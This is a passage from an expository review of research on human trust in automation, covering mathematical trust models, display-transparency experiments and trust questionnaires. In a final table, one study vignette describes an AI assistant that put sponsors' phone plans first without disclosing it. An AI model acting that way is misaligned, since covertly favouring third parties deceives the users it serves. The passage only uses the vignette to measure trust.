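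The value *k* represents how well the display shows what the machine can do, with lower values meaning a clearer display. At *k* = 1, the operator's belief matches the machine's capability immediately. At *k* = 2, each step closes half the remaining gap, so closing 90 per cent of it takes 4 steps. At *k* = 10, each step closes a tenth, and the same change takes 22 steps. A clearer display speeds up the loss of trust in a failing machine just as much as the growth of trust in a good one. This expresses Muir's prediction about observability mathematically, though Gao and Lee built it into the model as an assumption.

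They also allowed for automation that people can observe only while they use it, such as a photocopier's automatic sorter. When the operator can't see how it performs, belief drifts back towards its starting value. So an operator who has stopped using a bad pump may slowly come to think well of it again without learning anything new about it. Lee and See instead describe a wary operator who keeps their low opinion. The model can approximate this if the drift is slow enough.

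Gao and Lee tested the model on data from 24 people who ran the plant in four-minute trials, with either a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant or irrelevant noise. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variation in use across four conditions. However, they chose some of the settings by searching for a good fit to the same data, so these results are not strictly predictions. For instance, they set *k* at 2 for the informative sound and 10 for the noise.

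Their checks on individual settings are more informative. In the condition with the 79 per cent fit, the fit fell to 6 per cent when they reduced the threshold to zero, and to 4 per cent when they raised it a great deal. Setting *s* to 1, which removes the inertia of trust apart from any lag in belief, still gave a fit of 77 per cent. In that condition at least, fitting the data depended much more on reluctance to switch than on slow-moving trust. Someone reading a log of the controls could therefore mistake an operator's reluctance to switch for slow-moving trust.

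### Working back from interventions to trust

Researchers who want a machine to respond to its user's trust can't keep stopping the user to ask for a rating. In 2015, Xu and Dudek published OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, which infers trust from behaviour. It applies to a person who supervises a robot and occasionally steps in to help. At each moment the model holds a range of possible levels of trust between 0 and 1, each with a probability. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give its rule for the expected change:

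trust(*k*) = trust(*k*−1) + *c*₀ + *c*₁ × performance(*k*) + *c*₂ × [performance(*k*) − performance(*k*−1)]

Actual trust varies randomly around this value. A second equation gives the probability that the person intervenes, which depends on their trust, its latest change and whether the task has just changed. The model can also use occasional reports that trust has gone up or down, or a rating of its level.

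The inference uses Bayes' rule. To simplify, suppose trust can only be high or low, and both are equally likely at first. The supervisor intervenes in 10 per cent of periods when trust is high and 50 per cent when it is low. After one intervention, the probability that trust is high falls to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17

After a period without an intervention, the estimate rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64. A single intervention moves it further because interventions are rarer than periods without one.

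OPTIMo predicted supervisors' behaviour accurately in a laboratory simulation. But any such model has to assume a link between trust and behaviour before it can infer one from the other. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) treated trust as a hidden state, either high or low. They explicitly assumed that trust causes people to comply with advice and that workload affects only how fast people respond.

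Their own experiment suggests how this could go wrong. People searched simulated buildings that might contain gunmen, and a robot advised them whether to wear light or heavy armour. A search took about 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 in light, but anyone who met gunmen in light armour lost another 20 seconds. If *q* is the chance that gunmen are present, light armour takes 3 + 20*q* seconds on average, which is faster only when *q* is below 0.2. Someone who correctly believes that the robot's reports of safety are right 75 per cent of the time should therefore ignore them and wear heavy armour. The model would treat this as a sign of low trust, though the person's trust matches the robot's record and only the penalty makes them cautious. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, still say it is unclear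 how far people's reported trust matches their use of automation.

### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang's model, published in 2021, is simpler and can represent slow recovery. It keeps two running totals, *α* for good experiences and *β* for bad ones. Each success adds a weight *w*ₛ to *α*, and each failure adds a weight *w*_f to *β*. The person's trust at any moment follows a beta distribution, a curve for quantities between 0 and 1, whose average is

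trust = *α* / (*α* + *β*)

Suppose someone starts with the equivalent of 8 successes and 2 failures, then counts each new success as 1 and each new failure as 4:

| Event | *α* | *β* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Five successes | 13 | 2 | 0.87 |
| One failure | 13 | 6 | 0.68 |
| Twenty-six successes | 39 | 6 | 0.87 |

A single failure undoes much more than the five successes achieved, and it takes 26 more to make up for it. In general, the number of successes needed is

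(*w*_f / *w*ₛ) × *α* / *β*

with both totals taken just before the failure. Here that is 4 × 13/2 = 26. If this person had counted a failure as 1, they would still have needed 6.5, or 7 in practice. Slow recovery is therefore not proof that people overreact to failures. When a machine has a good record, even an unbiased estimate of its success rate takes several successes to recover from one failure.

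Experience makes trust more stable in this model. Someone with totals of 130 and 20 also has a trust of 0.87, but one failure lowers it only to 0.84. They too need 26 successes to recover fully. The drawback is that old experience never loses weight. If the machine breaks down for good, it takes ten failures in a row to lower this person's trust to 0.68, the level the newcomer reached after one. Guo and Yang assumed that the machine's ability stays constant, in which case it is sensible to keep counting all past experience. Lee and Moray's equation would be better for an operator whose pump has just broken, because only 57 per cent of trust carries over.

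The failure weight also affects calibration. Someone who weights failures four times as heavily as successes, and uses a machine that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, will in the long run have a trust of 0.9 / (0.9 + 4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69. If trust is read as an estimate of the success rate, this person will undertrust the machine however long they use it. But if each failure does four times as much harm as a success does good, 0.69 may be a fair summary of the machine's value to them.

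Guo and Yang found that their model predicted trust better than Lee and Moray's equation or OPTIMo on data from an earlier experiment. Each participant in that experiment had 100 interactions with the automation in a fairly short time. The model assumes that every result is clearly good or bad and that the person learns it immediately. These assumptions fit a memory test better than a program that recommends drug doses.

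### Confidence and trust with AI advice

Two papers from 2026 fitted statistical models to people working with AI, and both suggest that self-confidence still matters. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used a regression to relate pathologists' reliance on AI advice to their confidence. Those who were more confident when working alone relied on the advice slightly less, as Lee and Moray's equation predicts, though the effect was borderline significant (coefficient −0.03, p = 0.050). Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more (coefficient 0.08, p < 0.001), but this result is harder to interpret because agreeing with the AI may have made them confident.

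*Authorship Drift* (2026) tracked people's trust and self-efficacy turn by turn as they wrote with a language model. Gao and Lee use "self-efficacy" for a lasting personality trait, so a rating that changes within one session is closer to what they call self-confidence. Trust mostly stayed stable, and rose overall more often than it fell. Self-efficacy declined during the session, though less among people with higher trust. If Lee and Moray's equation applies to writing, people could rely more on the model as a session goes on only because they have lost confidence in themselves. A researcher who saw only the growing reliance might wrongly conclude that their trust in the model had grown.

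### Is the fitted number trust?

Fitting these equations can show how quickly people lose and regain trust, and how much they differ. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* points out that two people may have the same trust at one moment but react differently to what follows. For example, suppose two people both have totals of 13 for successes and 2 for failures. After one more failure, trust falls to 0.81 for a person who counts it as 1 and to 0.68 for a person who counts it as 4. A questionnaire given before that failure would have found no difference between them. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) describes a driving-simulator study by Hu and colleagues in which different demographic groups needed different parameters.

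Different settings can produce the same curve, though. Doubling the starting totals and both weights in the beta model leaves average trust unchanged at every step. A person who starts with few preconceptions may therefore look just like one who starts with many and reacts strongly to each new experience. Only the scatter of their ratings around the average could distinguish them. Averaging over people can also make sudden losses of trust look gradual. If half of a group abruptly lose trust on the third trial and the rest on the sixth, the group's average declines in stages. Gao and Lee's own illustration of inertia in trust averages data from six people.

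A more basic uncertainty is what the fitted number represents. The beta model would suit people's estimates of how often an aid is right at least as well as their ratings of how far they trust it, since with equal weights it is a standard way to estimate a success rate. Distinguishing trust from estimated reliability requires something that changes one but not the other. News that managers had tuned a pump against the operators' interests could do this. On Muir's account, trust should then fall even though the pump's record had not changed, but the beta model has no term for such news.

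A model with no trust in it can also reproduce much of the behaviour that researchers attribute to trust. In *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues used data from 16 people who searched aerial images for a target. On each trial, people chose between an instant automatic aid that was right 70 per cent of the time and one that was always right but took five seconds to appear. Information about the age of the data or the number of sensors helped them predict when the fast aid would fail.

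The model stored each trial as a memory and gave more weight to recent trials and to those that resembled the current one. It then chose the aid with the shorter expected search time. Blaha and colleagues used standard settings for human memory and did not tune them to these participants. The fast aid was reliable about as often when the model chose it as when people did, and both the model and the people overestimated its reliability on average. The model matched people less well when only one kind of information was available, because it then rejected the fast aid more often than they did on trials where the aid would have worked.

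## Experiments on showing operators what a machine is doing

Gao and Lee's model assumes that a clearer display makes people lose trust in a failing machine as quickly as they gain trust in a good one, which has to be tested by experiment. People could use help calibrating their trust. Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* (2016) describes an experiment by Xi Jessie Yang and Katja Hölttä-Otto in which automated aids advised people during a memory test. People tended to trust very reliable aids too little and very unreliable ones too much. Their trust matched the aids' reliability better as they gained experience, but gaining experience with a bad aid exposes people to its mistakes, which a good display might help them avoid.

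### Reasons why an aid might be wrong

Designers can tell operators why a machine sometimes fails. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether it had detected one. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

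This result is to be expected, because the explanation leaves out how often the errors happen. Students who learn that the aid sometimes mistakes a shadow for a person cannot tell from that alone whether it does so on one slide in a hundred or on forty. The explanation makes each mistake less surprising, much like the excuses that trusting partners accept in Rempel's questionnaire.

These students may not have needed to rely more on the aid. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, an earlier experiment with the same kind of slides, 91 students judged 226 slides either alone or with an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 per cent of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse at every level of reliability, with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.13.

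Even so, an explanation that only made people more compliant could improve their scores. Suppose it leads them to accept an extra 5 per cent of the aid's verdicts, whether right or wrong. With an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time, they gain three correct answers per hundred slides and lose two. Their scores rise slightly although they are no better at spotting the aid's mistakes, so higher scores alone don't show that trust is better calibrated.

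Later papers have sometimes reported the 2003 result differently. Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, cite it as showing that giving reasons for failure led to more appropriate reliance, whereas Dzindolet and colleagues summarized it as showing that reliance rose even when trust was unwarranted. Seppelt and Lee also cite the study as finding that continuous feedback on the aid's performance made reliance more appropriate. This is easier to believe, because feedback on a bad aid looks different from feedback on a good one.

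### How confident the machine is now

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can both cause a stall, but they call for different responses. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half received continually updated information about its confidence.

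The pilots who received updates had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The last result is fairly direct evidence of better calibration, although an estimate of accuracy is not quite the same as trust.

A pilot who knows only an aid's overall reliability can't tell which pieces of its advice to reject. An aid might be right in 95 per cent of easy cases and 65 per cent of hard ones, with both equally common, while the pilot alone would be right in 75 per cent of either kind. A pilot who knows only the overall figure of 80 per cent should follow the aid every time, and will be right in 80 per cent of cases. A pilot who can also recognise the hard cases should decide those alone, and by relying on the aid less will be right in (95 + 75) / 2 = 85 per cent.

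The form of the advice also matters. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a display of the aircraft's icing status, and nine had a display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with commands and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Perhaps a pilot who has to work out a response from the status has one more chance to notice that the information is wrong.

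Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, studied how closely people follow a displayed level of confidence. Forty-one students each saw 192 simulated radar images for a second apiece and decided whether each contained an enemy target. On most trials, an aid gave its confidence that a target was present as 75, 50 or 25 per cent. These figures were honest, since targets appeared in those proportions. The results for the clearer images were as follows, with the last column worked out from the others:

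| Displayed confidence | Images on which people reported a target | False alarms as a share of images without a target | False alarms per 24 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 63% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 52% | 40% | 4.8 |
| 25% | 34% | 26% | 4.7 |

The students' reports followed the aid's confidence closely. Spain and Bliss regard the rising share of false alarms as a drawback of displaying confidence, and compare it to using the aid as a substitute for thinking. The last column casts doubt on this. At 75 per cent confidence only 6 images in 24 had no target, so the higher rate produced fewer false alarms in total. It also makes sense to require less evidence of a target when one is likely. If anything, the students followed the aid's confidence too little. At 75 per cent confidence they were right on about 70 per cent of the images, but reporting a target every time would have made them right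 on 75 per cent.

More worryingly, the aid's reputation influenced the students when the images were poor. Some had read that it was a highly advanced system with superior test scores, and others that it was obsolete, though its confidence meant the same in both cases. With clear images the description made no reliable difference. With poor images and 50 per cent confidence, students reported a target 66 per cent of the time with the "expert" aid and 53 per cent with the "novice" one. At 75 per cent confidence the figures were 85 and 74 per cent, a difference on the borderline of significance. Students with the "novice" aid therefore stayed close to the true proportions, while those with the "expert" aid went well above them. In Lee and See's terms, people took the analogical route when they couldn't see well enough to judge for themselves.

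### A cruise control that shows its limits

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance behind the one in front. The system in Seppelt and Lee's experiment held a gap of 1.5 seconds, but it could brake no harder than 0.28 g, and heavy rain could make its radar lose the car ahead. Twenty-four drivers each completed four 20-minute drives in a simulator, two with the cruise control available. Half of the drivers had a small dashboard screen showing a yellow shape that moved down and grew as they closed in on the car in front. The shape was a triangle when they were catching up and a trapezoid when the other car was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the cruise control's braking limit.

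When nothing was going wrong, both groups used the cruise control roughly two-thirds of the time. When the traffic ahead braked too hard for the cruise control to handle, drivers without the display took longer to brake as the failures became more serious, whereas drivers with the display reacted about as quickly to the worst failures as to the mildest. The drivers without the display had five collisions and the others had none. The display doesn't seem to have overloaded anyone, since drivers with it also answered questions in a side task faster (2.9 seconds against 4.1 in the rain).

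The five collisions are weaker evidence than they appear, because the statistical test treated them as independent, and one or two bad drivers could have caused them all. The display also did not reliably change the overall proportion of safe and unsafe interventions. Seppelt and Lee conclude that it encouraged drivers in heavy traffic to take over before they had to, but their evidence is mainly that drivers did so eight times with the display and twice without it.

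The display showed drivers the road as well as the cruise control, and it made their following distances more consistent even when the cruise control was off. Some of the faster braking may therefore have come from a better view of the car in front rather than a better understanding of what the cruise control could do. The drivers didn't rate their trust, so the experiment can't show whether it changed.

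In the rain, the display made no difference to how drivers dealt with failures. One reason is that they mostly switched the cruise control off when it rained, so they had few failures to deal with. The display's design was also at fault. The shape faded as the rain got heavier, to signal doubt about the radar, but Seppelt and Lee think the fading hid a better clue, which was that the shape froze whenever the radar lost the other car. In traffic, drivers could see the hard braking that the cruise control couldn't match, but in the rain nothing on the road showed them that the radar had dropped out, which was what they most needed to know.

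### Learning about a fault before it happens

Designers can also tell people about faults before they use the machine at all. In another driving simulator, 47 people rode in a car that drove itself along a motorway while they played a game on a tablet. About half of them had learned beforehand that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors. They had also experienced the resulting emergency stop in practice. The others knew only that the car would go into a safe mode if it malfunctioned. Partway through the drive, about half of each group had a malfunction, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 as follows:

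| | Before the malfunction | Just after it | After more driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forewarned (12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Not forewarned (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |

Trust dipped and then recovered among the people without the warning, but hardly changed among those who had it. By the end of the drive, both groups were at about 5.9. The warning hadn't noticeably lowered trust before the drive either. Trust then averaged 5.19 among all the people with the warning and 5.33 among all those without it, a difference well within chance.

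The forewarned drivers' trust barely fell, either when they heard the warning or when the fault occurred. This steady trust may not have been well calibrated. A fault they already expected gave them no reason to trust the car less, but the warning should have lowered their trust unless they had already assumed that the car was about that fallible. They may have been reassured to know that the fault occurred only in certain conditions and ended in a safe stop, which would be quite reasonable. Or the warning may have worked as an excuse made in advance, as it seems to have done for the students looking for soldiers.

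A comparison with a worse car would help to decide between these explanations, but everyone rode in the same car. The researchers also measured trust but not reliance. The forewarned drivers had practised the emergency stop as well, so it isn't clear how much the explanation they were given contributed. With groups this small, a significant dip in trust in only one is poor evidence that the two differed.

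### Plans, reasons and projections

A robot that chooses its own route has more to show than a cruise control does. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divided the information that such a machine can give its operator into three levels. They took the idea from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together, and project what will happen next. Take a robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers:

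- Level 1 is its current state, goals and plans. The robot is heading for the rally point by the northern road.
- Level 2 is its reasoning and the constraints it is working under. It chose that road because it is short of time.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, and how uncertain this is. It should arrive in 20 minutes with a third of its battery left.

The levels don't have to build on each other. Someone in a hurry might need only the plan and the expected result.

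In Chen and colleagues' account, a good interface leads people to accept more of the machine's correct suggestions and override more of its incorrect ones. They did not expect transparency to increase trust in every case, which agrees with Muir's theory. They included another category for operators who rightly reject a suggestion but replace it with another wrong answer, since an operator who knows the robot is mistaken may not know what to do instead.

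*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment in which Selkowitz and colleagues tested the levels with a simulated supply robot. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot on a screen. They used four versions of the screen, which showed the first level alone, then added reasons, then projections, and finally uncertainty. With projections, participants were better at predicting the robot's future state. They also understood the reasons for its actions better than when they saw only its plans and reasons, perhaps because seeing an action's intended result makes the reason for it clearer. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit, and none of the versions increased workload.

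Trust was also highest with projections, and showing uncertainty did not raise it further. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports the same pattern from two studies. However, Selkowitz and colleagues compared screens, not good and bad robots. If the robot is equally capable with every screen, a rise in trust could mean that people are correcting undertrust or starting to overtrust it.

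Performance is more informative when operators could realistically make the wrong choice. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles with help from a program that recommended a best and a second-best plan for each mission. Both performance and trust rose as the program became more transparent. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, say that operators across their studies consistently did better with more transparent machines and considered them more trustworthy. The improvement in performance supports the model, but the increase in trust is harder to count in its favour because the 2014 report had warned against expecting one.

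Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested directly for overtrust in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while a program recommended route changes, giving no reasons, some reasons, or reasons with additional information. People were less complacent when they could see the program's reasoning. But when it added the extra information, which was ambiguous, they became more complacent again and their trust was less well calibrated. In a second experiment, the reasoning had little effect. Details that operators can't interpret won't help them catch mistakes, but may well make the program seem thorough.

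### A machine with good manners

Greater trust is a poor test of a display if people can come to trust a machine more for reasons unrelated to what it can do. In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, Parasuraman and Miller (2004) tried to raise trust in this way. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, flew a simulated aircraft by joystick, managed its fuel and diagnosed engine faults. An automated aid told them which engine readings to check, and its advice was right for either 6 or 8 faults out of 10.

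The researchers also varied how polite the aid was. The polite version gave five seconds' warning before offering advice, stayed silent if the person was already doing what it would have recommended, and waited for them to finish before moving on. The rude version interrupted without warning and pressed people to start the next check before they had finished the last. One participant said, "I hated it when it kept interrupting me."

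Politeness and higher reliability in the aid each significantly raised trust and the share of faults that people diagnosed correctly. People with the polite, less reliable aid correctly diagnosed almost as many faults as people with the rude, more reliable one. Parasuraman and Miller present this as evidence that etiquette affects whether people use automation, but they report results for trust and diagnosis and give no separate figures for how often people followed the aid's advice.

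The polite aid was better to work with, even though its advice was no more accurate, because interrupting someone in the middle of a diagnosis makes the diagnosis harder. To check whether interruption alone explained the result, the researchers gave four more people general reminders instead of specific instructions, and found that intrusive reminders made no significant difference. However, a test with four people could have detected only a very large difference. An operator could reasonably prefer the polite aid, but would be wrong to conclude from its politeness that its diagnoses were more likely to be right.

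### Telling a good moment from a bad one

In these experiments, information about a machine is useful rather than merely flattering if it would have been different had the machine been about to fail. A confidence of 25 per cent meets this test, as does a yellow triangle about to cross a dashed line. A robot's projections also meet it, but more slowly, because the operator has to wait to see whether they come true. An "expert" label and good manners do not meet it, because they stay the same when the advice is wrong.

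Telling operators why a machine makes errors can make their trust in it more or less accurate. A driver who knows that glare from white lorries causes errors can see a lorry coming and get ready to take over. A student who knows that an aid mistakes shadows for soldiers can use this only if they can find the shadow in the slide. If they can't, they have learned only that the aid's mistakes are understandable, and they may forgive more of them.

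These experiments support Muir's claim that people can use a better view of a machine to decide when to rely on it. It is much less certain that seeing a bad machine more clearly lowers their trust in it. The pilots' estimates of their aid's accuracy are the closest these experiments come to measuring this. Most of the other experiments either measured behaviour but not trust, or measured trust in a machine that performed equally well regardless of what people knew about it.

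## Questionnaires that measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually have to measure it by asking people. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. The questions vary widely, and some of the most popular are poorly suited to showing whether people's trust matches what a machine can do.

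### One question for each idea

Muir and Moray asked one question about each part of Muir's theory, and operators answered by marking a 100-millimetre line. According to Lee, the left end meant no trust, faith or competence, and the right end meant an extremely high level.

These questions are quick to answer and follow the theory closely. But the competence and responsibility items each combine two questions. An operator who thinks that the pump does its intended task but lets the volume of milk drift cannot express both judgments with one mark for responsibility.

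Relying on one question also makes errors hard to detect. If an operator's mark for faith moves from 60 to 70, they may have gained faith in the pump, or they may have marked the line carelessly. When researchers ask several questions about the same thing and average the answers, careless marks tend to cancel out. Researchers can also roughly estimate the size of such errors from how much the answers disagree. Psychologists call a set of questions like this a scale.

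### A scale built from words

In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) wanted to use data to choose what the questions should cover, because earlier questionnaires had been based on their creators' theories. They published the scale in a journal in 2000. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 studies and found that 16 used this scale, more than used any other.

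Seven graduate students in linguistics or English wrote down what trust and distrust meant to them, and judged whether each of 138 words had anything to do with trust. The researchers then added and removed words to produce a list of 96. Next, 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust, thinking of automated systems, other people or trust in general. The researchers kept 30 words, half of them close to trust, such as "love", and half opposed to it, such as "sneaky". Another 30 people then rated how similar the words were in all 435 pairs.

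A cluster analysis, which groups items by similarity, sorted the words into 12 clusters, and the researchers wrote one statement for each. "Cruel" and "harm" became a statement about harmful outcomes. "Love" and "friendship" shared a cluster with "honesty" and "reliability", and that cluster became "The system is reliable". "Familiarity" had its own cluster, which became "I am familiar with the system". Five statements are negative, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are positive. People rate each one from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

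*Trust in Automation* (2025), a review in the online HRI Scale Database at George Mason University, notes that the participants had judged words but had not yet rated a machine, and that it is unclear whether anyone tested the statements. The reviewers also noticed that the clusters behind the statements seem to match those for trust between people, which would be a serious mistake in a scale for machines. But the 1998 report's written description of the machine clusters fits the statements, so the researchers probably swapped the captions of two diagrams.

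Jian and colleagues knew the scale still needed validating. They suggested making an automated system worse and checking whether people's trust ratings and their use of the system fell together.

### Consistency and validity

Factor analysis identifies answers that rise and fall together from one person to the next. If people who call a system reliable also tend to call it dependable, the analysis attributes both answers to a common factor. An exploratory analysis searches for groups of related answers, while a confirmatory analysis tests how well a grouping that the researchers have proposed reproduces the correlations in the data.

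Internal consistency is how closely the answers within a scale agree. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which for standardised answers is

α = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

where *k* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between them. Researchers usually consider a value above 0.8 good. With 12 questions and an average correlation of 0.57, alpha is 0.94.

A high alpha does not show that a scale measures only one thing. Suppose 12 questions split into groups of five and seven, with a correlation of 0.7 between questions in the same group and none between questions in different groups. The average correlation over all 66 pairs is 0.33, and alpha is still 0.85.

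A scale is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, tested the validity of the Jian scale by having 540 people read short stories about AI systems. In one story, a virtual assistant had previously recommended either a good phone plan or one with poor reception and too little data. Trust scores were higher for the better version of every system. The familiarity statement, however, correlated only 0.33 to 0.39 with the total score, which is unsurprising because people can be very familiar with a machine they don't trust.

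People who generally trusted machines also tended to trust the AI systems more, at least when the systems had performed well. A general tendency to trust other people made little difference. This is consistent with Muir's model, which borrows the structure of trust between people but doesn't claim that operators who trust other people more will also trust machines more.

McGrath and colleagues also produced a short version, with three statements about being confident in the system, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. Its alpha was 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between the three statements. People were more or less responding to the same statement three times, so the high alpha is little evidence of how well the short scale covers trust.

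The short scale also predicted whether people said they would use the assistant. Together with the other measures, it accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in their intentions in one study and 88 per cent in another. But the intention item "I would follow the system's recommendation" is very close in meaning to the trust item "I can trust the AI assistant". Participants also had no real recommendation to follow. When people checked facts with a working AI system, their rated trust was only loosely related to how readily they followed its advice.

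### Scales that start from theory

In 2000, Madsen and Gregor published a scale that measures trust in computers. Cui, Zhuang and colleagues describe three of its parts in *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024). Perceived reliability is whether users think the system works consistently. Perceived understandability is whether they can form a picture of how it works and predict what it will do. Faith is whether they expect it to cope with situations it hasn't yet faced.

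In 2017, Chancey and colleagues used these parts of the questionnaire, lightly revised, to measure Lee and See's performance, process and purpose. Cui and colleagues object that reliability is only one aspect of performance and that Chancey and colleagues didn't report any test of validity. Faith matches purpose even less closely, because users can expect a program to handle new cases without knowing why it was built.

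Moritz Körber's 2019 scale follows Lee and See more closely. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists its 19 statements. Some concern competence and predictability, while others concern the people who made the system, such as "The developers are trustworthy". The statements about developers come close to what Muir meant by responsibility, which the question about the pump did not cover. Dairy operators whose managers had tuned the pump against their interests could report that distrust here, though they might have to specify that they meant the managers rather than the developers. Körber treated familiarity and a general tendency to trust automation as separate influences on trust, so neither needs to count towards the trust score.

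Körber tested the 19-statement scale on only 58 people. In a sample that small, a correlation of 0.5 between two statements has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.28 to 0.67. A factor analysis groups the statements using the correlations between all 171 pairs, so any grouping it finds is uncertain.

Cui and colleagues wrote their own questionnaire statements for Lee and See's three bases of trust. When they asked people about products they had used, the answers fell into three groups, as the theory predicts. When they asked about products people had only read about, the answers fell into two. Someone who has never ridden in a self-driving car has little reason to distinguish how well it performs from how it works. This makes it difficult to measure trust before and after people use a system, because the same questions may measure different things each time.

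The parts of a scale can also overlap so much that separate scores are of little use. In one of Lee's plants, ratings of competence and responsibility had a correlation of 0.97. If an explanation raised both ratings, a researcher could not tell which belief it had changed.

### Is distrust the low end of trust?

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites because ratings of how closely words were related to trust and to distrust had a correlation of about −0.95. This means that words more closely related to trust, such as "honesty", tended to be less related to distrust. Because the researchers calculated the correlation across words rather than people, it doesn't show whether someone can trust and distrust the same system.

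Scharowski and colleagues tested this with 1,485 people, who each watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot and rated both systems. Each person saw one system perform well and the other badly. In the videos of bad performance, the car didn't appear to slow down for a pedestrian, and the chatbot said that the sky was brown.

A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a one-factor model, but it met only one of two thresholds for good fit. Its RMSEA, an index of misfit that should be below 0.06, was 0.103, compared with 0.157 for the one-factor model. On another index, which should be at least 0.95, the two-factor model scored 0.952 and the one-factor model 0.887.

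Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70 across all the ratings. This overstates how closely the two were related, because differences between the good and bad systems pushed the scores in opposite directions. The averages and standard deviations that Scharowski and colleagues report imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

The two factors might come from the wording. Every distrust statement in the Jian scale is negative and every trust statement is positive, and some people misread negative statements or tend to agree with any statement. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that theory and people's emotions support the distinction. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings were more closely related to distrust. However, wording could also produce this pattern, since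 people who readily agree with positive statements may also report more positive feelings.

The statement "The system has integrity" concerns honesty, as "The system is deceptive" does, but is worded positively. In McGrath and colleagues' factor analysis, it grouped with the other positive statements, which suggests that the grouping depends partly on wording. This isn't conclusive, because people may take a machine's integrity to mean that it is soundly built.

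A sensible user can be wary of a system they trust. In McGrath and colleagues' first study, the statement about being wary loaded on both factors. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a survey in China, used another scale, which paired a reverse-scored question about wariness with a positive question. Both were meant to measure competence, but answers to the two questions were barely correlated.

McGrath and colleagues think one overall score is acceptable because the scale's consistency is high, but a high alpha isn't enough to show this. Scharowski and colleagues recommend averaging the five distrust statements and the seven trust statements separately. This is safer whatever the cause of the two factors, because a single score can hide large differences. To calculate a single score, researchers first reverse the answers to the distrust statements by subtracting them from 8. A newcomer who marks 2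 for everything then gets (7 × 2 + 5 × 6) / 12 ≈ 3.7. An experienced user who marks 5 for every trust statement and 6 for every distrust statement gets (7 × 5 + 5 × 2) / 12 ≈ 3.8. The newcomer may not know what to expect, which Rempel would call low trust, while the experienced user has definite reasons both to trust the system and to distrust it.

### How wording moves the score

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the Jian scale skews answers towards the positive end. They counted at least 100 reports that had used the scale unaltered. The bias does little harm when researchers compare two groups who answered the same questions, but it matters when researchers want to know whether people trust a system too much.

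McGrath and colleagues' data show how the choice of statements can affect scores. Different people read the same stories about the phone-plan assistant and answered either the full scale or the short one:

| What the assistant had done | Full scale | Short scale |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended a bad plan | 3.45 | 2.66 |
| Recommended a good plan | 5.05 | 5.22 |
| Put sponsors' plans first without saying so | 3.19 | 2.92 |
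| Ranked plans by quality | 4.79 | 5.30 |

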